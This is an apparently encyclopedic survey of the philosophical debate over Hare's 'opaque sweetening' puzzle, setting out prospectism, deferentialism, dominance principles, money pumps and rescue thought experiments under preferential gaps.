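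To show how such reasoning can go wrong, they describe a case called Two Charitable Boxes. Your house has burned down with all your clothes in it. A charity tossed a coin, which you did not see, to decide which of two boxes would get a voucher for a suit shop (A) and which would get a voucher for a casual clothes shop (B). It also added a dollar (D) to the right-hand box. If the coin landed heads, it added a suit (S) to both boxes.

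| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | A + S + D | B + D |
| Left box | B + S | A |

You generally have a gap between outcomes with the suit-shop voucher and outcomes with the casual one. The exception is B + S, which you vastly prefer to everything else in the table, because you could dress comfortably most of the time and still impress your bosses at the monthly meeting. It seems clear that you should take the left box, which gives you a one-in-two chance of B + S.

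Suppose we list the reasons item by item. Each box gives you an even chance of each of three things: the suit-shop voucher, the casual voucher and a suit. The right box also gives you a dollar. You then have a reason to take the right box and none to take the left, so by Hare's principle you should take the right box, which is the wrong answer. Bales and colleagues blame the itemising. They hold that reasons should attach to whole outcomes, such as a suit together with casual clothes, and that Hare's argument about the holidays makes the same mistake by treating the dollar separately.

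The example works against the careless form of the argument but not against prospectism, which assigns utilities to whole outcomes. Suppose that, on some completion, B + S has a utility of 30 and every other outcome in the table has a utility between 10 and 12. The left box's expected utility is then at least 20, and the right box's is at most 12. The two cases also differ because a suit is worth much more to someone whose other clothes are casual, while the dollar is worth about the same to the prize-winner whichever holiday comes with it.

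Francis and Gustafsson offer a version of the argument that does not depend on listing items. They start from the respects in which a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose the boxes hold the two careers from their example, the better-paid one as a lawyer and the more fulfilling one as a poet, and the dollar is a small rise in salary:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Lawyer + $1 | Poet + $1 |
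| Plain box | Poet | Lawyer |

The plain box offers more fulfilment on heads and the sweetened box offers more by the same amount on tails, so with a fair coin the two are equal on average. If lawyers earn $60,000 more than poets, the sweetened box pays $60,001 more on heads and $59,999 less on tails, which leaves it a dollar ahead on average. The sweetened box is therefore equal to the plain box in one respect that the chooser cares about and better in the other. The chooser never has to decide how much fulfilment is worth in money, which is the judgment that the gap leaves open.

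This method also handles the charity's boxes, where you care about comfort, looking smart at work, and money. The left box is more comfortable on heads and the right box is more comfortable on tails, so comfort cancels out. On heads, either box lets you look smart, but on tails only the left box does. The left box therefore has an advantage to weigh against the dollar, and the method no longer implies that you have no reason to choose that box.

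The repair rests on two assumptions that a defender of the plain box can question. The first is that an advantage in one state can cancel an equal advantage in another. The second is that this cancelling may be done within each respect, before the chooser compares the outcomes as wholes. Someone who thinks that only the overall comparison of outcomes matters will compare the careers first and find a gap in both states. Even so, the repaired argument explains the case for the sweetened box. The dollar matters because it is the only difference left once the other considerations balance.

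### Rescuing strangers

Hare's interest in the puzzle was partly moral. In *Perfectly Balanced Interests* (2009), a year before *Take the sugar*, he discussed why choices that involve a conflict of interest between people seem to differ morally from other choices. Rescues are the clearest examples. Hare says that in some important cases the answer depends on how one resolves the general problem about small bonuses. His book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013) applies prospectism to such cases.

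The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one of them. You are in a rowing boat, and two people, Andy and Ben, are stranded in different places. Rowing left will save one of them in three hours, and rowing right will save the other in two and a half. If you knew who was where, you might have no preference between saving Andy in two and a half hours and saving Ben in three, because half an hour is too small a difference to decide between two lives. But you do not know, and each of them is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

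| | Andy on the right | Ben on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Row right | Andy saved in 2½ hours | Ben saved in 2½ hours |
| Row left | Ben saved in 3 hours | Andy saved in 3 hours |

The half-hour plays the same role as the dollar, and prospectism requires you to row right. Andy has the same chance of rescue whichever way you row, but he would be rescued sooner if you row right, and the same is true of Ben. Rowing right is therefore better in prospect for both of them. This reasoning is close to Francis and Gustafsson's, with each person's interests in place of pay or fulfilment.

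The sensitivity to uneven odds matters a good deal here, because the gap between saving one person and saving another is presumably very wide compared with the value of half an hour. Slight evidence that Ben is on the left would then be enough to make rowing left permissible. Hare's conclusion holds for strangers when you know nothing about who is where, but it may no longer hold if you glimpse a familiar coat.

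The reviewer doubts the conclusion even for strangers. If prospectism is correct, choosing which of two unidentified people to save calls for the same decision as choosing whether to save one person in three hours or in two and a half, while someone else dies out of reach either way. But you decide who lives only in the first choice. The reviewer finds it natural to expect this moral difference to change the right decision in at least one such pair of cases, which would make prospectism false. According to the reviewer, Hare does not consider this objection and argues instead from the general merits of prospectism and its rival, while calling the choice between them "a difficult, open problem".

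The rowing case alone is a weak basis for the objection, since most people would probably row right. A review by Harman (2015) describes a harder case from the book. You have just rescued one of three people, Amy, Brian and Celia, but the person is taped into a gorilla suit, so you cannot tell who it is. The other two face slow and painful deaths on a distant island, and you lack the fuel to reach them. You could get there by killing your passenger quickly and painlessly and using the body as fuel. For all you know, the passenger is equally likely to be any of the three. Killing the passenger therefore gives each of them a two-in-three chance of a long life and a one-in-three chance of a painless death, while not killing gives each only a one-in-three chance of a long life and a two-in-three chance of a painful death. Hare concludes that a person who cared about all three would kill the passenger.

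Harman suggests that an opponent could give the person in the suit a name, say Sam. Killing Sam does not give Sam a two-in-three chance of survival. The prospects are better for Amy, Brian and Celia, but much worse for Sam, who is one of them. Hare could reply that the name "Sam" doesn't identify which of the three is in the suit, so your concern for Sam is already part of your concern for the three. The opponent can still say that you owe the person on your boat a justification for the killing, and that good odds for Amy, Brian and Celia do not justify it.

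## Opening the boxes first: deferring to what you would prefer with full information

Hare calls his other theory *deferentialism*. If the prize-winner could look inside both boxes, she would see one holiday with a dollar and the other without. Whichever holiday had the dollar, she would be torn, and she would think it rational to take the plain box. She can work this out while the boxes are still closed, so according to deferentialism, she may defer to her better-informed self and take the plain box now.

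This idea resembles a principle about belief called Reflection, which is roughly that someone who knows what she will believe later should believe it now. Bales and colleagues point out that the counterexamples to Reflection tend to involve people who will be irrational later, or who will learn something very special that others have no access to. Neither problem arises for someone who looks into a box.

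### The argument from full information

Francis and Gustafsson think the prize-winner must take the sweetened box, but they also give what they consider the best argument against that view. They state it for any two gambles, and applied to the boxes it goes as follows.

1. If there is no state in which she prefers the contents of the sweetened box, she can be certain that with full information she would not prefer that box.
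2. If she can be certain of this, rationality does not require her to prefer the sweetened box now.
3. So if there is no state in which she prefers the contents of the sweetened box, rationality does not require her to prefer that box now.

Premise 1 assumes that looking inside the boxes would not change how she feels about the holidays. If seeing a ski voucher would make her want to ski, she could not be sure that she would still be torn. But the argument needs only a rational chooser whose preferences between the prizes would stay the same, and having stable preferences is not irrational.

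The argument depends mainly on Premise 2, which its defenders support in two ways. One appeals to deference to what you would prefer with full information, and the other, from Schoenfield, appeals to the purpose of a theory of choice. The deference argument comes first here because Hare's theory turns it into a rule for choosing.

### A separate completion for each state

Prospectism evaluates every option on one completion at a time. Deferentialism allows a different completion for each state:

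1. List the states and the coherent completions of the agent's preferences.
2. Assign a completion to each state. The completions may differ from state to state.
3. Work out each option's expected utility, taking the utility of its outcome in each state from the completion assigned to that state.
4. Permit an option if it comes first, or ties for first, on at least one such assignment.

Doody sketches the theory in these terms and adds that the choice of completions is subject to certain constraints. Some are needed because the units of a utility function are arbitrary, so multiplying every number by a thousand leaves the ranking unchanged. If the utilities for heads could be scaled up freely while those for tails stayed fixed, any option that did better on heads would come first overall. In the examples below, a dollar adds 0.1 to the utility of either holiday on every completion, which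 prevents this.

For the two boxes, suppose we assign heads a completion that puts the ski week at 6 and the beach week at 10, and assign tails one with the numbers reversed.

| | Heads (ski 6, beach 10) | Tails (ski 10, beach 6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Plain box | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The plain box ranks first, so she may take it. If we swap the two completions, the sweetened box has an expected utility of 10.1 and the plain box has 6, so she may also take the sweetened box.

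With one box, the choice on heads is between A+ and A, and on tails it is between B+ and B. Every completion ranks the version with the dollar higher by 0.1, so no assignment ranks the box without the dollar higher, and she must take the dollar. Deferentialism therefore agrees with the intuition about one box without extending it to two. It can treat the two cases differently because it depends on which outcomes occur in the same state, which a list of chances leaves out.

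These verdicts do not depend on the odds. In the table above, the plain box leads by 3.9 on both heads and tails, so weighting the coin does not change its lead. If a die replaces the coin, she may still take either of the two boxes, and she must still take the dollar when there is only one box. Bales and colleagues object that prospectism's verdicts depend on the odds while the intuition about one box does not. That objection does not apply to deferentialism.

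Deferentialism does sometimes require a particular choice. In the case of the burned house, a suit together with casual clothes has a utility of 30, and every other outcome has a utility between 10 and 12. The left box is therefore better by at least 18 if the coin lands heads and worse by at most 2 if it lands tails. With a fair coin, it has the higher expected utility on every assignment, so deferentialism requires you to take it, as intuition suggests.

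A prospectist may find the assignments peculiar because the table makes skiing worth more on tails than on heads, although the prize-winner doesn't care how the coin lands. A deferentialist can reply that an assignment shows that in each state, taken separately, her gap allows the plain box to be the better choice. Like a single completion, it isn't meant to describe her. But this reply will satisfy only those who already think we should consider the states separately.

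Hare's moral cases make the permission harder to accept. In the rowing case, one person is on the left and another on the right, and you can reach the one on the right half an hour sooner. According to the review of *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, deferentialism lets you have no preference between rowing left and rowing right, because you would have none if you knew who was where. You could then row left and reach someone later than necessary, for no reason you could name. Anyone sure this would be wrong has some evidence against deferentialism.

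### Which attitudes deserve deference

It is not always permissible for a person to defer to an attitude that she knows her informed self would have. Francis and Gustafsson show this with a case they call *Chancy Sugar*, in which both options lead to the same prize and a coin toss only decides which option comes with a bonus.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on heads | A+ | A |
| Sugar on tails | A | A+ |

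Once she saw the coin, she would prefer one option to the other, so she knows that her informed self would not be indifferent. But she should be indifferent before she sees it, because the coin is fair and each option gives her the same prize plus an even chance of the bonus. She would therefore be mistaken to defer to her informed self by not being indifferent now.

Perhaps she should defer only to positive attitudes, about how two options compare, and not to negative ones, about how they do not compare. Francis and Gustafsson doubt that anyone can make this distinction precisely, and think that making it would not help anyway. "I prefer one of these to the other" looks like a positive description, and in Chancy Sugar she knows that it will be true of her informed self.

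She might instead defer only to attitudes that settle what she should choose. Francis and Gustafsson's next case rules this out. Someone can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet, where a winning bet pays one dollar and a losing bet costs ten. If this person saw how the coin landed, they would prefer having placed the winning bet to not betting, and that preference would settle that they shouldn't abstain. Yet each bet loses $4.50 on average, so abstaining is the only rational choice for someone who simply wants more money on average. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the argument needs an explanation of why "does not prefer" should deserve deference when these other attitudes don't.

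The deferentialist could require the agent's attitude to the two options to be the same in every state. Between any two options, she either prefers the first, prefers the second, is indifferent, or has a gap, and she may defer only when the same one of these four holds in every state. She may not defer in Chancy Sugar, because her preference switches with the coin. "Not indifferent" isn't one of the four, since it covers both opposite preferences and a gap. She may not defer in the betting case either, because how abstaining compares with a given bet also depends on the coin. She may defer with the two closed boxes, because she has a gap on heads and a gap on tails.

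This proposal fits Doody's account of why states matter to those who would let the agent refuse the dollar. On that account, they want her attitude to two options to match the relation she knows holds between their outcomes. But the proposal supports only a weaker claim than the general conclusion of the argument from full information. Suppose two options' outcomes tie on heads but have a gap between them on tails. Neither option is ever worse, yet no single verdict holds in both states. The proposal also treats a gap as a verdict with the same standing as a preference. That is easier to defend if a gap is what Chang calls parity, a fourth way for things to compare, than if it is an unfinished ranking.

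Even if the proposal fails, that undermines only a defence of deferentialism, not its verdicts. In Chancy Sugar, each option is 0.1 ahead in one state and 0.1 behind in the other, so they tie and the agent may take either. The betting case involves no gaps, so the procedure reduces to ordinary expected utility, which requires the agent to abstain.

### One idea under several names

Several philosophers have turned the thought behind the refusal into a principle. Their versions overlap so much that the literature often treats them together, but their conditions differ.

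| Principle | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Never Worse Principle (Doody) | In no state does the agent disprefer the option's outcome to an alternative's | She may choose the option |
| Competitiveness (Bales and colleagues) | In every state, the action's consequences are no worse than those of any alternative | She may perform the action |
| Statewise Maximality (Francis and Gustafsson) | It is rational to have preferences on which, in every state, one gamble's outcome is not preferred to another's | It is rational not to prefer that gamble to the other |
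| LINK (Schoenfield) | The agent is rationally certain that neither of two options will bring about greater value than the other | She may choose either |

Bales and colleagues regard Hare's principle of Recognition as essentially the same idea as Competitiveness, though they note that Hare does not make clear how closely it follows dominance reasoning.

Competitiveness and the Never Worse Principle differ little. Statewise Maximality concerns preference rather than choice, and it applies only if the agent's attitudes are rational. If preference gaps are irrational, it therefore doesn't imply that the prize-winner may lack a preference for the box with the added dollar.

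LINK concerns value rather than preference. Schoenfield assumes that some outcomes are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, although she lets readers who disagree substitute preferences. The principle covers only choices in which nothing but value matters, so it would not apply if the donor in her charity case had promised the money to the school. Unlike the other principles, it also has a second clause, which requires an agent to choose an option if she is certain that it will bring about greater value.

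### A gap is not a tie

Bales and colleagues recommend Competitiveness because it resembles ordinary dominance reasoning. Everyone accepts that an agent may choose an option whose outcome is at least as good as every alternative's in every state. Competitiveness replaces "at least as good as" with "no worse than".

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* argues that this replacement breaks the reasoning that makes the ordinary principle compelling. That reasoning starts with an option that is at least as good as its rivals in every state. If no rival also meets this condition, the option weakly dominates them all and the agent should take it. If a rival does, the two are equally good in every state, so they are the same in every way that matters to a rational choice, and she may take one if she may take the other.

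Neither box is ever worse than the other, but their contents are never equally good. One box has a dollar and the other does not, and they hold different holidays in each state, so we cannot argue that the boxes are the same in every way that matters. The analogy therefore does not rule out that, when several options are never worse than one another, rationality requires choosing the one with the best chances.

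The deferentialist can answer that permission to choose between options with a gap doesn't depend on their being the same. Suppose the boxes are open, and the prize-winner sees the ski week plus a dollar in one and the beach week in the other. These are very different prizes, but she may take the beach week because it is not worse. If she doesn't need a tie when the boxes are open, the deferentialist can argue, she shouldn't need one when they are closed. This answer doesn't restore the analogy with dominance, but it supports the Never Worse Principle in a different way, by appealing to what everyone who accepts gaps already says about choice without uncertainty.

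### Asking for no more than value

Schoenfield defends LINK without the analogy, by asking why anyone would want a theory of expected value. She borrows an example from Frank Jackson. A child is extremely ill, and you can give her one of three pills. Pill A will cure her but will probably cause a mild headache. One of pills B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but you don't know which is which. You should give pill A, even though you know that one of the others would turn out better. A theory of expected value explains why, and it offers guidance to people who care about results but don't know which choice will bring the best one.

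LINK does not conflict with this advice, because there is no particular pill that you can be certain will do better than pill A. LINK applies only when you are certain how the options compare. Schoenfield argues that if you are certain one option will bring about a better outcome, a theory that recommends the other makes no sense for someone who cares about value. And if you are certain that neither option will bring about a better outcome, a theory that still requires one of them requires something beyond value. She says such a theory has an "expected-value fetish" and compares it to a doctor who tells you to eat spinach instead of kale, though you know that neither would make you healthier than the other.

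She argues against a rule she calls Unanimity, which requires an agent to choose one option over another if it has the higher expected value on every acceptable way of assigning numbers. Every such assignment gives the sweetened box an expected value 0.1 higher than the other box's. Unanimity therefore requires taking the sweetened box, LINK does not, and she concludes that Unanimity is false. This conclusion also affects the decision rules proposed for people with imprecise probabilities, which rest on a counterpart of Unanimity. She does not think we can avoid the problem by treating gaps as vagueness. It would then be indeterminate which holiday is better, and it would be strange if a person who knew this, and cared only about value, were still determinately obliged to take a particular box.

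Many people feel that we should choose the option with the extra dollar. Schoenfield's explanation is that we rarely know that two outcomes are on a par. As long as one might be better, or the two might be equal, a sensible theory can recommend the sweetened option and still satisfy LINK. When we do know that they are on a par, our habit of taking the bonus may carry over. She also suggests that refusing to do a kindness that requires no sacrifice, such as giving the traveller a lift, might reveal a bad character without being impermissible. She admits that this second suggestion needs more work, and it would hardly explain why someone should feel uneasy about leaving a dollar behind.

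*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* disputes her claim that a theory without LINK cannot do its job. Prospectism rejects LINK and still gives plenty of guidance, so the question is whether that guidance is right. The paper also notes that Newcomb's problem makes LINK controversial even for agents with complete preferences. In that problem, a closed box contains either a million dollars or nothing, and a thousand dollars sits beside it in plain view. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to leave the thousand. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you a thousand dollars more, so LINK requires it. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because it counts your choice as evidence about what the predictor did.

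This example weakens Schoenfield's claim that traditional expected value theory satisfies LINK, but it does limited damage to her argument about the boxes. Evidential decision theory violates LINK's clause about options that are certain to be better, while prospectism violates the clause about options that are certain not to be better. Causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes, satisfies both clauses when there is a single utility function. Doody, who raises the objection, thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong.

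Francis and Gustafsson grant that a theory of choice should serve our preferences over final outcomes. They consider doing this by adding up how much better one gamble does than the other in each state, weighted by probability, and counting states with a gap as neutral. This would justify refusing the dollar, but it would also support a stronger principle that leads to circular preferences. Deferentialism, though, does not count gaps as neutral. In the table for the two boxes, each gap favours the plain box by 3.9, and on another assignment each favours the sweetened box by 4.1. A defender of the refusal can therefore accept the argument against neutrality and still keep Hare's procedure.

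They propose caring about outcomes through the particular respects in which we prefer them, such as pay and fulfilment, which favours the dollar. On this view, LINK's side has an "overall-ranking fetish", because it attaches importance to whether one outcome beats another overall, apart from the considerations that make it better or worse. Each side thus accuses the other of a fetish, and settling either accusation requires deciding whether an agent should first compare whole outcomes within each state or first add up each consideration across states.

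### Nothing to say for the plain box

A prospectist can also return to Hare's argument from reasons, according to which the prize-winner can cite the dollar in favour of the sweetened box and nothing in favour of the plain one. If she took the plain box, she cannot explain her choice by saying she knew her prize would be no worse than the alternative. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* points out that this is equally true of the sweetened box.

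Hare uses the same idea to explain why the Never Worse Principle seems attractive. Usually, learning that an option is no worse than its rival changes what reasons we have. If it is no worse because it is better, we have a reason to take it. If it is no worse because the two are exactly equal, we cannot have more reason to take the rival. But if it is no worse because there is a gap, we may still have a reason to take one option and none to take the other, and the principle then misleads us.

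Doody proposes a weaker version of LINK that allows for this. According to *Weak Link*, an agent may choose an option if she knows that no alternative is more valuable and she also has some reason to choose it. The prize-winner can't use Weak Link to defend the plain box unless she can find such a reason.

Schoenfield thinks she might. Whether the donor has a reason to go west that is not also a reason to go east depends on how we count reasons. The reason "I could help one of the two programmes" applies to both directions, but "I could help whichever programme is in the west" applies only to going west. Similarly, the prize-winner could mention whatever is distinctively good about the holiday in the plain box. She knows it has some attraction the other holiday lacks, even if she doesn't know whether that is the sea or the snow.

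This probably would not satisfy anyone who asked for an explanation, since the prize-winner could say the same of the holiday in the sweetened box and then add the dollar. Schoenfield goes further in the other reply and questions whether an extra reason on one side must tip the balance. Reasons do not always add together, and a new reason for an action can weaken the existing ones. Schoenfield finds this unsurprising where there are gaps, since small improvements do not close them. The deferentialist may also deny that a permissible choice needs anything in its favour that its rivals lack. On this view, the prize-winner can defend herself by saying that taking the dollar would not have got her anything she prefers to what she took. This excuses her refusal without giving her a reason to refuse, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether an excuse is enough.

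### A sure holiday against a mixed ticket

Some friends of the refusal want a principle with more force. Recall the two tickets that ordinary dominance could not rank.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure ticket | A+ | A+ |
| Mixed ticket | A | B |

Bales and colleagues share the intuition that she should take the sure ticket, and explain it with a principle they call *Strong Competitiveness*. If some of the available actions are competitive, meaning that they satisfy Competitiveness, and others are not, the agent must choose a competitive one. The sure ticket is competitive but the mixed ticket is not, because it does worse on heads, so she must not take the mixed ticket.

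Under deferentialism, she may take the mixed ticket. On heads, every completion puts the sure ticket ahead by 0.1. On tails, we may use the completion with the ski week at 6 and the beach week at 10, which puts the mixed ticket ahead by 3.9. At even odds, the mixed ticket's expected value is therefore 1.9 higher. In general, if q is the probability of tails and s is the value the dollar adds, the mixed ticket is permissible whenever some completion puts the beach week ahead of the ski week by at least s ÷ q. That is twice the dollar's value at even odds, and a hundred times its value if tails has only a 1% chance. The condition is the same under prospectism, so the case does not favour either of Hare's theories over the other.

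Bales and colleagues find much of deferentialism appealing but have a reservation about it because of this result, and they propose no repair. The problem may instead be Strong Competitiveness. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* rejects the principle because it can require a choice for the sake of a minute chance of a minute gain. If heads had a probability of one in a million, the prize-winner would almost certainly be choosing between the ski week with a dollar and the beach week, and she is torn between those. Strong Competitiveness would still forbid the mixed ticket because of a one-in-a-million chance that it would leave her a dollar worse off. The paper adds that neither Strong Competitiveness nor Competitiveness entails the other, so a deferentialist can give up the first and keep the second.

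The soured flip is harder for the deferentialist to accept. The prize-winner could have either holiday directly, so she knows that with full information she would never pay to flip a coin between them. If the coin lands heads, she would rather have the ski week without the fee, and if it lands tails, the beach week without the fee. Yet Hare's procedure permits the flip if it may assign any completion to each state. For example, it could assign the ski week 10 and the beach week 6 on heads, and the reverse on tails. With a fee worth 0.1, the flip then has an expected utility of 9.9, while each holiday has 8. A deferentialist can compare the flip to pill A, which is also never the best choice in hindsight. But pill A protects the child from a danger that depends on which pill is which, whereas the flip protects the prize-winner only against the possibility that skiing is worth more to her on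 heads than on tails, and she does not care how the coin lands.

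## Rebuilding the puzzle from simpler bets: arguments that the bonus must be taken

Prospectism requires the prize-winner to take the sweetened box. Several philosophers also argue for this conclusion from principles about simpler bets. Most of these principles look harmless individually, but anyone who thinks she may refuse the sweetened box has to reject at least one of them.

### Better chances at every level

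On the usual definition, which Francis and Gustafsson give, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome of either gamble, the first is at least as likely as the second to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for at least one of these outcomes it is more likely to do so. The principle of stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer the dominating gamble.

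This asks for very little. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes it as the idea that one should prefer a given chance of a better payoff to the same chance of a worse one, and notes that on its face it leaves an agent free to be as bold or as cautious as she likes. Tarsney is writing about payoffs that we can put numbers on, however, and the prize-winner's holidays are not like that. Applied to her boxes, the definition gives these chances:

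| Chance of something at least as good as | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ |
| B | ½ | ½ |
| A+ | ½ | 0 |
| B+ | ½ | 0 |

In the first row, the probability for the sweetened box is only one half because B+ is not at least as good as A. The sweetened box's probability is never lower than the plain box's and is higher in two rows, so the sweetened box stochastically dominates the plain one.

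This is the principle behind Bader's case for the dollar in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*. As Doody reports the reasoning, how good things could have been matters, as well as how an option compares with what would have happened otherwise. The sweetened box will certainly give her something better than a prize she could just as well have got from the plain box. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti came close to the puzzle before Hare. Lederman credits them with noticing in 2008 that stochastic dominance conflicts with a principle much like the one behind the refusal.

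The usual definition goes wrong when preferences have gaps. Suppose the organisers offer the prize-winner a choice between two tickets. The ordinary ticket yields the ski week or the beach week. The reckless ticket yields both holidays if a coin lands heads and a week in hospital if it lands tails.

| Chance of something at least as good as | Reckless ticket | Ordinary ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Both holidays | ½ | 0 |
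| A | ½ | ½ |
| B | ½ | ½ |
| A week in hospital | 1 | 1 |

The reckless ticket is never behind and is once ahead, so it counts as dominant under the definition. She would then have to prefer an even chance of hospital to a certain holiday, however bad the hospital was. This can't be right. If the ski week has a utility of 10, the beach week 6, both together 16 and the hospital −100, the reckless ticket has an expected utility of −42 and the ordinary ticket has 8.

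Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, makes the point with a writer called Inga, who wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere and has a gap between getting only the coffee and getting only the atmosphere. At the first of two cafés, she has an equal chance of getting both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere. At the second, she has a two-in-three chance of getting both and a one-in-three chance of finding it closed and losing most of her writing day. By the usual definition, the second café dominates the first, no matter how much a lost day matters to her.

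The mistake is to test only levels that correspond to a single outcome, such as "at least as good as the ski week" or "at least as good as the beach week". The prize-winner also cares about her chance of getting something at least as good as *one or the other*. The ordinary ticket guarantees this, while the reckless ticket gives her only a one-half chance.

Russell therefore compares gambles by how likely they are to land in certain sets of outcomes. A set is *upward-closed* if, whenever it contains an outcome, it contains every outcome at least as good. One gamble weakly dominates another if it is at least as likely to land in every upward-closed set, and strictly dominates it if the other does not weakly dominate it in return. The set containing A, B and both holidays is upward-closed, and the reckless ticket is less likely than the alternative to land in it, so the reckless ticket no longer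 dominates.

This repair does not change the verdict on the boxes. Among A, A+, B and B+ there are nine upward-closed sets, counting the empty one. Each contains neither ski week, A+ but not A, or both, and likewise for the beach weeks. For four of these sets, the two boxes have the same chance of holding a holiday in the set. The other five contain the dollar version of some holiday without the plain version, and for these the sweetened box has the better chance.

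Russell also gives a test that uses pairs. One gamble dominates another if we can match up their outcomes, with their probabilities, so that every outcome of the first is at least as good as its partner. The two tests agree when there are finitely many outcomes. When there are infinitely many, the test by sets can fail, and the test by pairs is the one to trust. For the boxes, we match A+ with A and B+ with B. The reckless ticket fails because its half chance of hospital has to be matched with a holiday.

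Defenders of refusal will reject the matching because it pairs A+ with A, which are in different columns of the prize-winner's table, and so ignores which state yields which prize. Russell shows that the repaired principle amounts to ordinary dominance plus, in effect, Neutrality, which defenders of refusal already reject.

Denying it everywhere would rule out the simplest explanation of why some bets are better than others. In another of Russell's examples, Lottie can choose between two bets on a card drawn from a shuffled deck. One wins her a scooter if the card is red, and the other wins her the scooter if it is a club. The bet on red doesn't dominate the bet on clubs, because the bet on clubs does better if a club is drawn. But the bet on red is better, since it has a one-in-two chance of winning and the bet on clubs has only a one-in-four chance. The simplest explanation is that a bet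 on clubs is as good as a bet on diamonds, and the bet on red dominates the bet on diamonds.

A defender of refusal can accept this reasoning for Lottie, whose bets involve no gaps, and reject it for the holidays. As Lederman points out, she then has to give up the independence axiom too. But she has a principled reason to treat the two cases differently if it matters what an agent can know about how the actual outcomes compare, so stochastic dominance alone won't persuade her. An argument that doesn't rely on swapping prizes across a gap would have a better chance.

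### Three gambles in a circle

Those who defend refusing the bonus often claim more than that refusal is permitted. If a preferential gap in some state favours neither option, it seems natural to set that state aside and decide by the remaining states. Francis and Gustafsson call the resulting principle *Strict Statewise Maximality*. Under this principle, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is never dispreferred and is preferred in some state. Bales and colleagues apply the same idea to choices in their principle of Strong Competitiveness, which they use to explain why the agent should take the sure ticket over the mixed one.

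To see what is wrong with it, suppose a fair die will decide between three prizes, and the winner can hold a red, white or blue ticket. These tickets are Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles.

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A+ | B | A |
| White | A | A+ | B |
| Blue | B | A | A+ |

If the die lands on 1 or 2, red does better than white because it yields A+ rather than A. On 3 or 4 she has a gap between B and A+, and on 5 or 6 between A and B. Red is sometimes better and never worse, so she must prefer it to white.

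The only state without a gap between white and blue is 3 or 4, where white yields A+ and blue yields A, so she must prefer white to blue.

That leaves blue and red to compare. She has a gap between B and A+ on 1 or 2, and another between A and B on 3 or 4. On 5 or 6, blue yields A+ and red yields A. So she must prefer blue to red, which makes her preferences cyclic.

Each ticket gives her a one-in-three chance of A+, of A and of B, so anyone who looks only at the chances will be indifferent between them. (Bader's paper contains an earlier attempt at such a cycle, which Francis and Gustafsson found did not quite work.)

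Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, explains how someone with circular preferences can lose money. The prize-winner starts with the red ticket and swaps it for the blue one, which she prefers. She then swaps blue for white. The trader now offers to return the red ticket for ten cents. She agrees, because even after paying she would do better with red than with white on 1 or 2, and the gaps in the other columns are too wide for ten cents to matter. She ends up with her original ticket and ten cents less.

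Someone might object that agents with incomplete preferences can lose money in similar ways whether or not they accept this principle, so the pump proves too much. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the best money pumps against cyclic preferences need fewer assumptions than those against incomplete ones. In this example, the prize-winner prefers what she is offered every time, so the trader never relies on her to make a swap she merely finds acceptable.

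The cycle does not refute the Never Worse Principle, which concerns only what the chooser is permitted to do, or deferentialism, which lets her choose either ticket from any pair. The defender of refusal can drop the stronger principle, but then loses the explanation Bales and colleagues gave for taking the sure ticket and can no longer say that gaps cancel out of a comparison.

Doody already takes the modest position that we may choose an option that is never worse and sometimes better, but need not prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson doubt that this position is stable, because Doody's reasons for the permission seem to them to be reasons for the preference too. That is a fair challenge to someone who defends refusal by counting the states in which each option is better. It has less force against someone who defends refusal by deferring to what she would think with the boxes open, because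 in the circle of tickets there is no single attitude she is sure to have once the die has landed.

### Two buttons

Doody's argument for taking the dollar breaks the choice between the boxes into a bet on the ski week and a bet on the beach week. A fair coin has landed, but the prize-winner has not seen the result. She can push a button marked "A" to get the ski week if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, or leave it alone and get the ski week on tails and nothing on heads. It seems clear that she should be indifferent between the two.

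A button marked "B" works the other way round. Pushing it gives her the beach week on tails, and leaving it alone gives her the beach week on heads. Again she should be indifferent between pushing it and not. Now suppose both buttons are in front of her.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push both | A | B |
| Push only "A" | A and B | Nothing |
| Push neither | B | A |

Pushing neither gives her the plain box's prizes, and pushing both gives her the sweetened box's prizes without the dollar. Doody gets from one to the other in four steps.

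1. Compare pushing neither with pushing only "A". On heads, pushing "A" adds a ski week to the beach week she would have had anyway. On tails, it costs her the ski week. She stands to gain exactly what she stands to lose, at even odds, so she should be indifferent.
2. Compare pushing only "A" with pushing both. Pushing "B" as well costs her the beach week on heads and gains it on tails. She should be indifferent again.
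3. Indifference is transitive, so she should be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing both.
4. Add a dollar to pushing both. By dominance, she prefers this to pushing both without the dollar, and so she must also prefer it to pushing neither.

Step 4 is the conclusion that she must take the sweetened box. Unlike the argument from Neutrality, this one doesn't require her to compare a ski week with a beach week. In each column of steps 1 and 2, one option gives her everything the other does plus a holiday, so her preferences have no gap there.

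Both steps rely on *Orthogonal Equipoise*, which applies when there is no gap between two options' outcomes in any state. The agent should then be indifferent if the probability-weighted average amount by which the first option might be better equals the corresponding average for the second. If she has no single utility function, Doody requires the averages to be equal on every coherent completion of her preferences.

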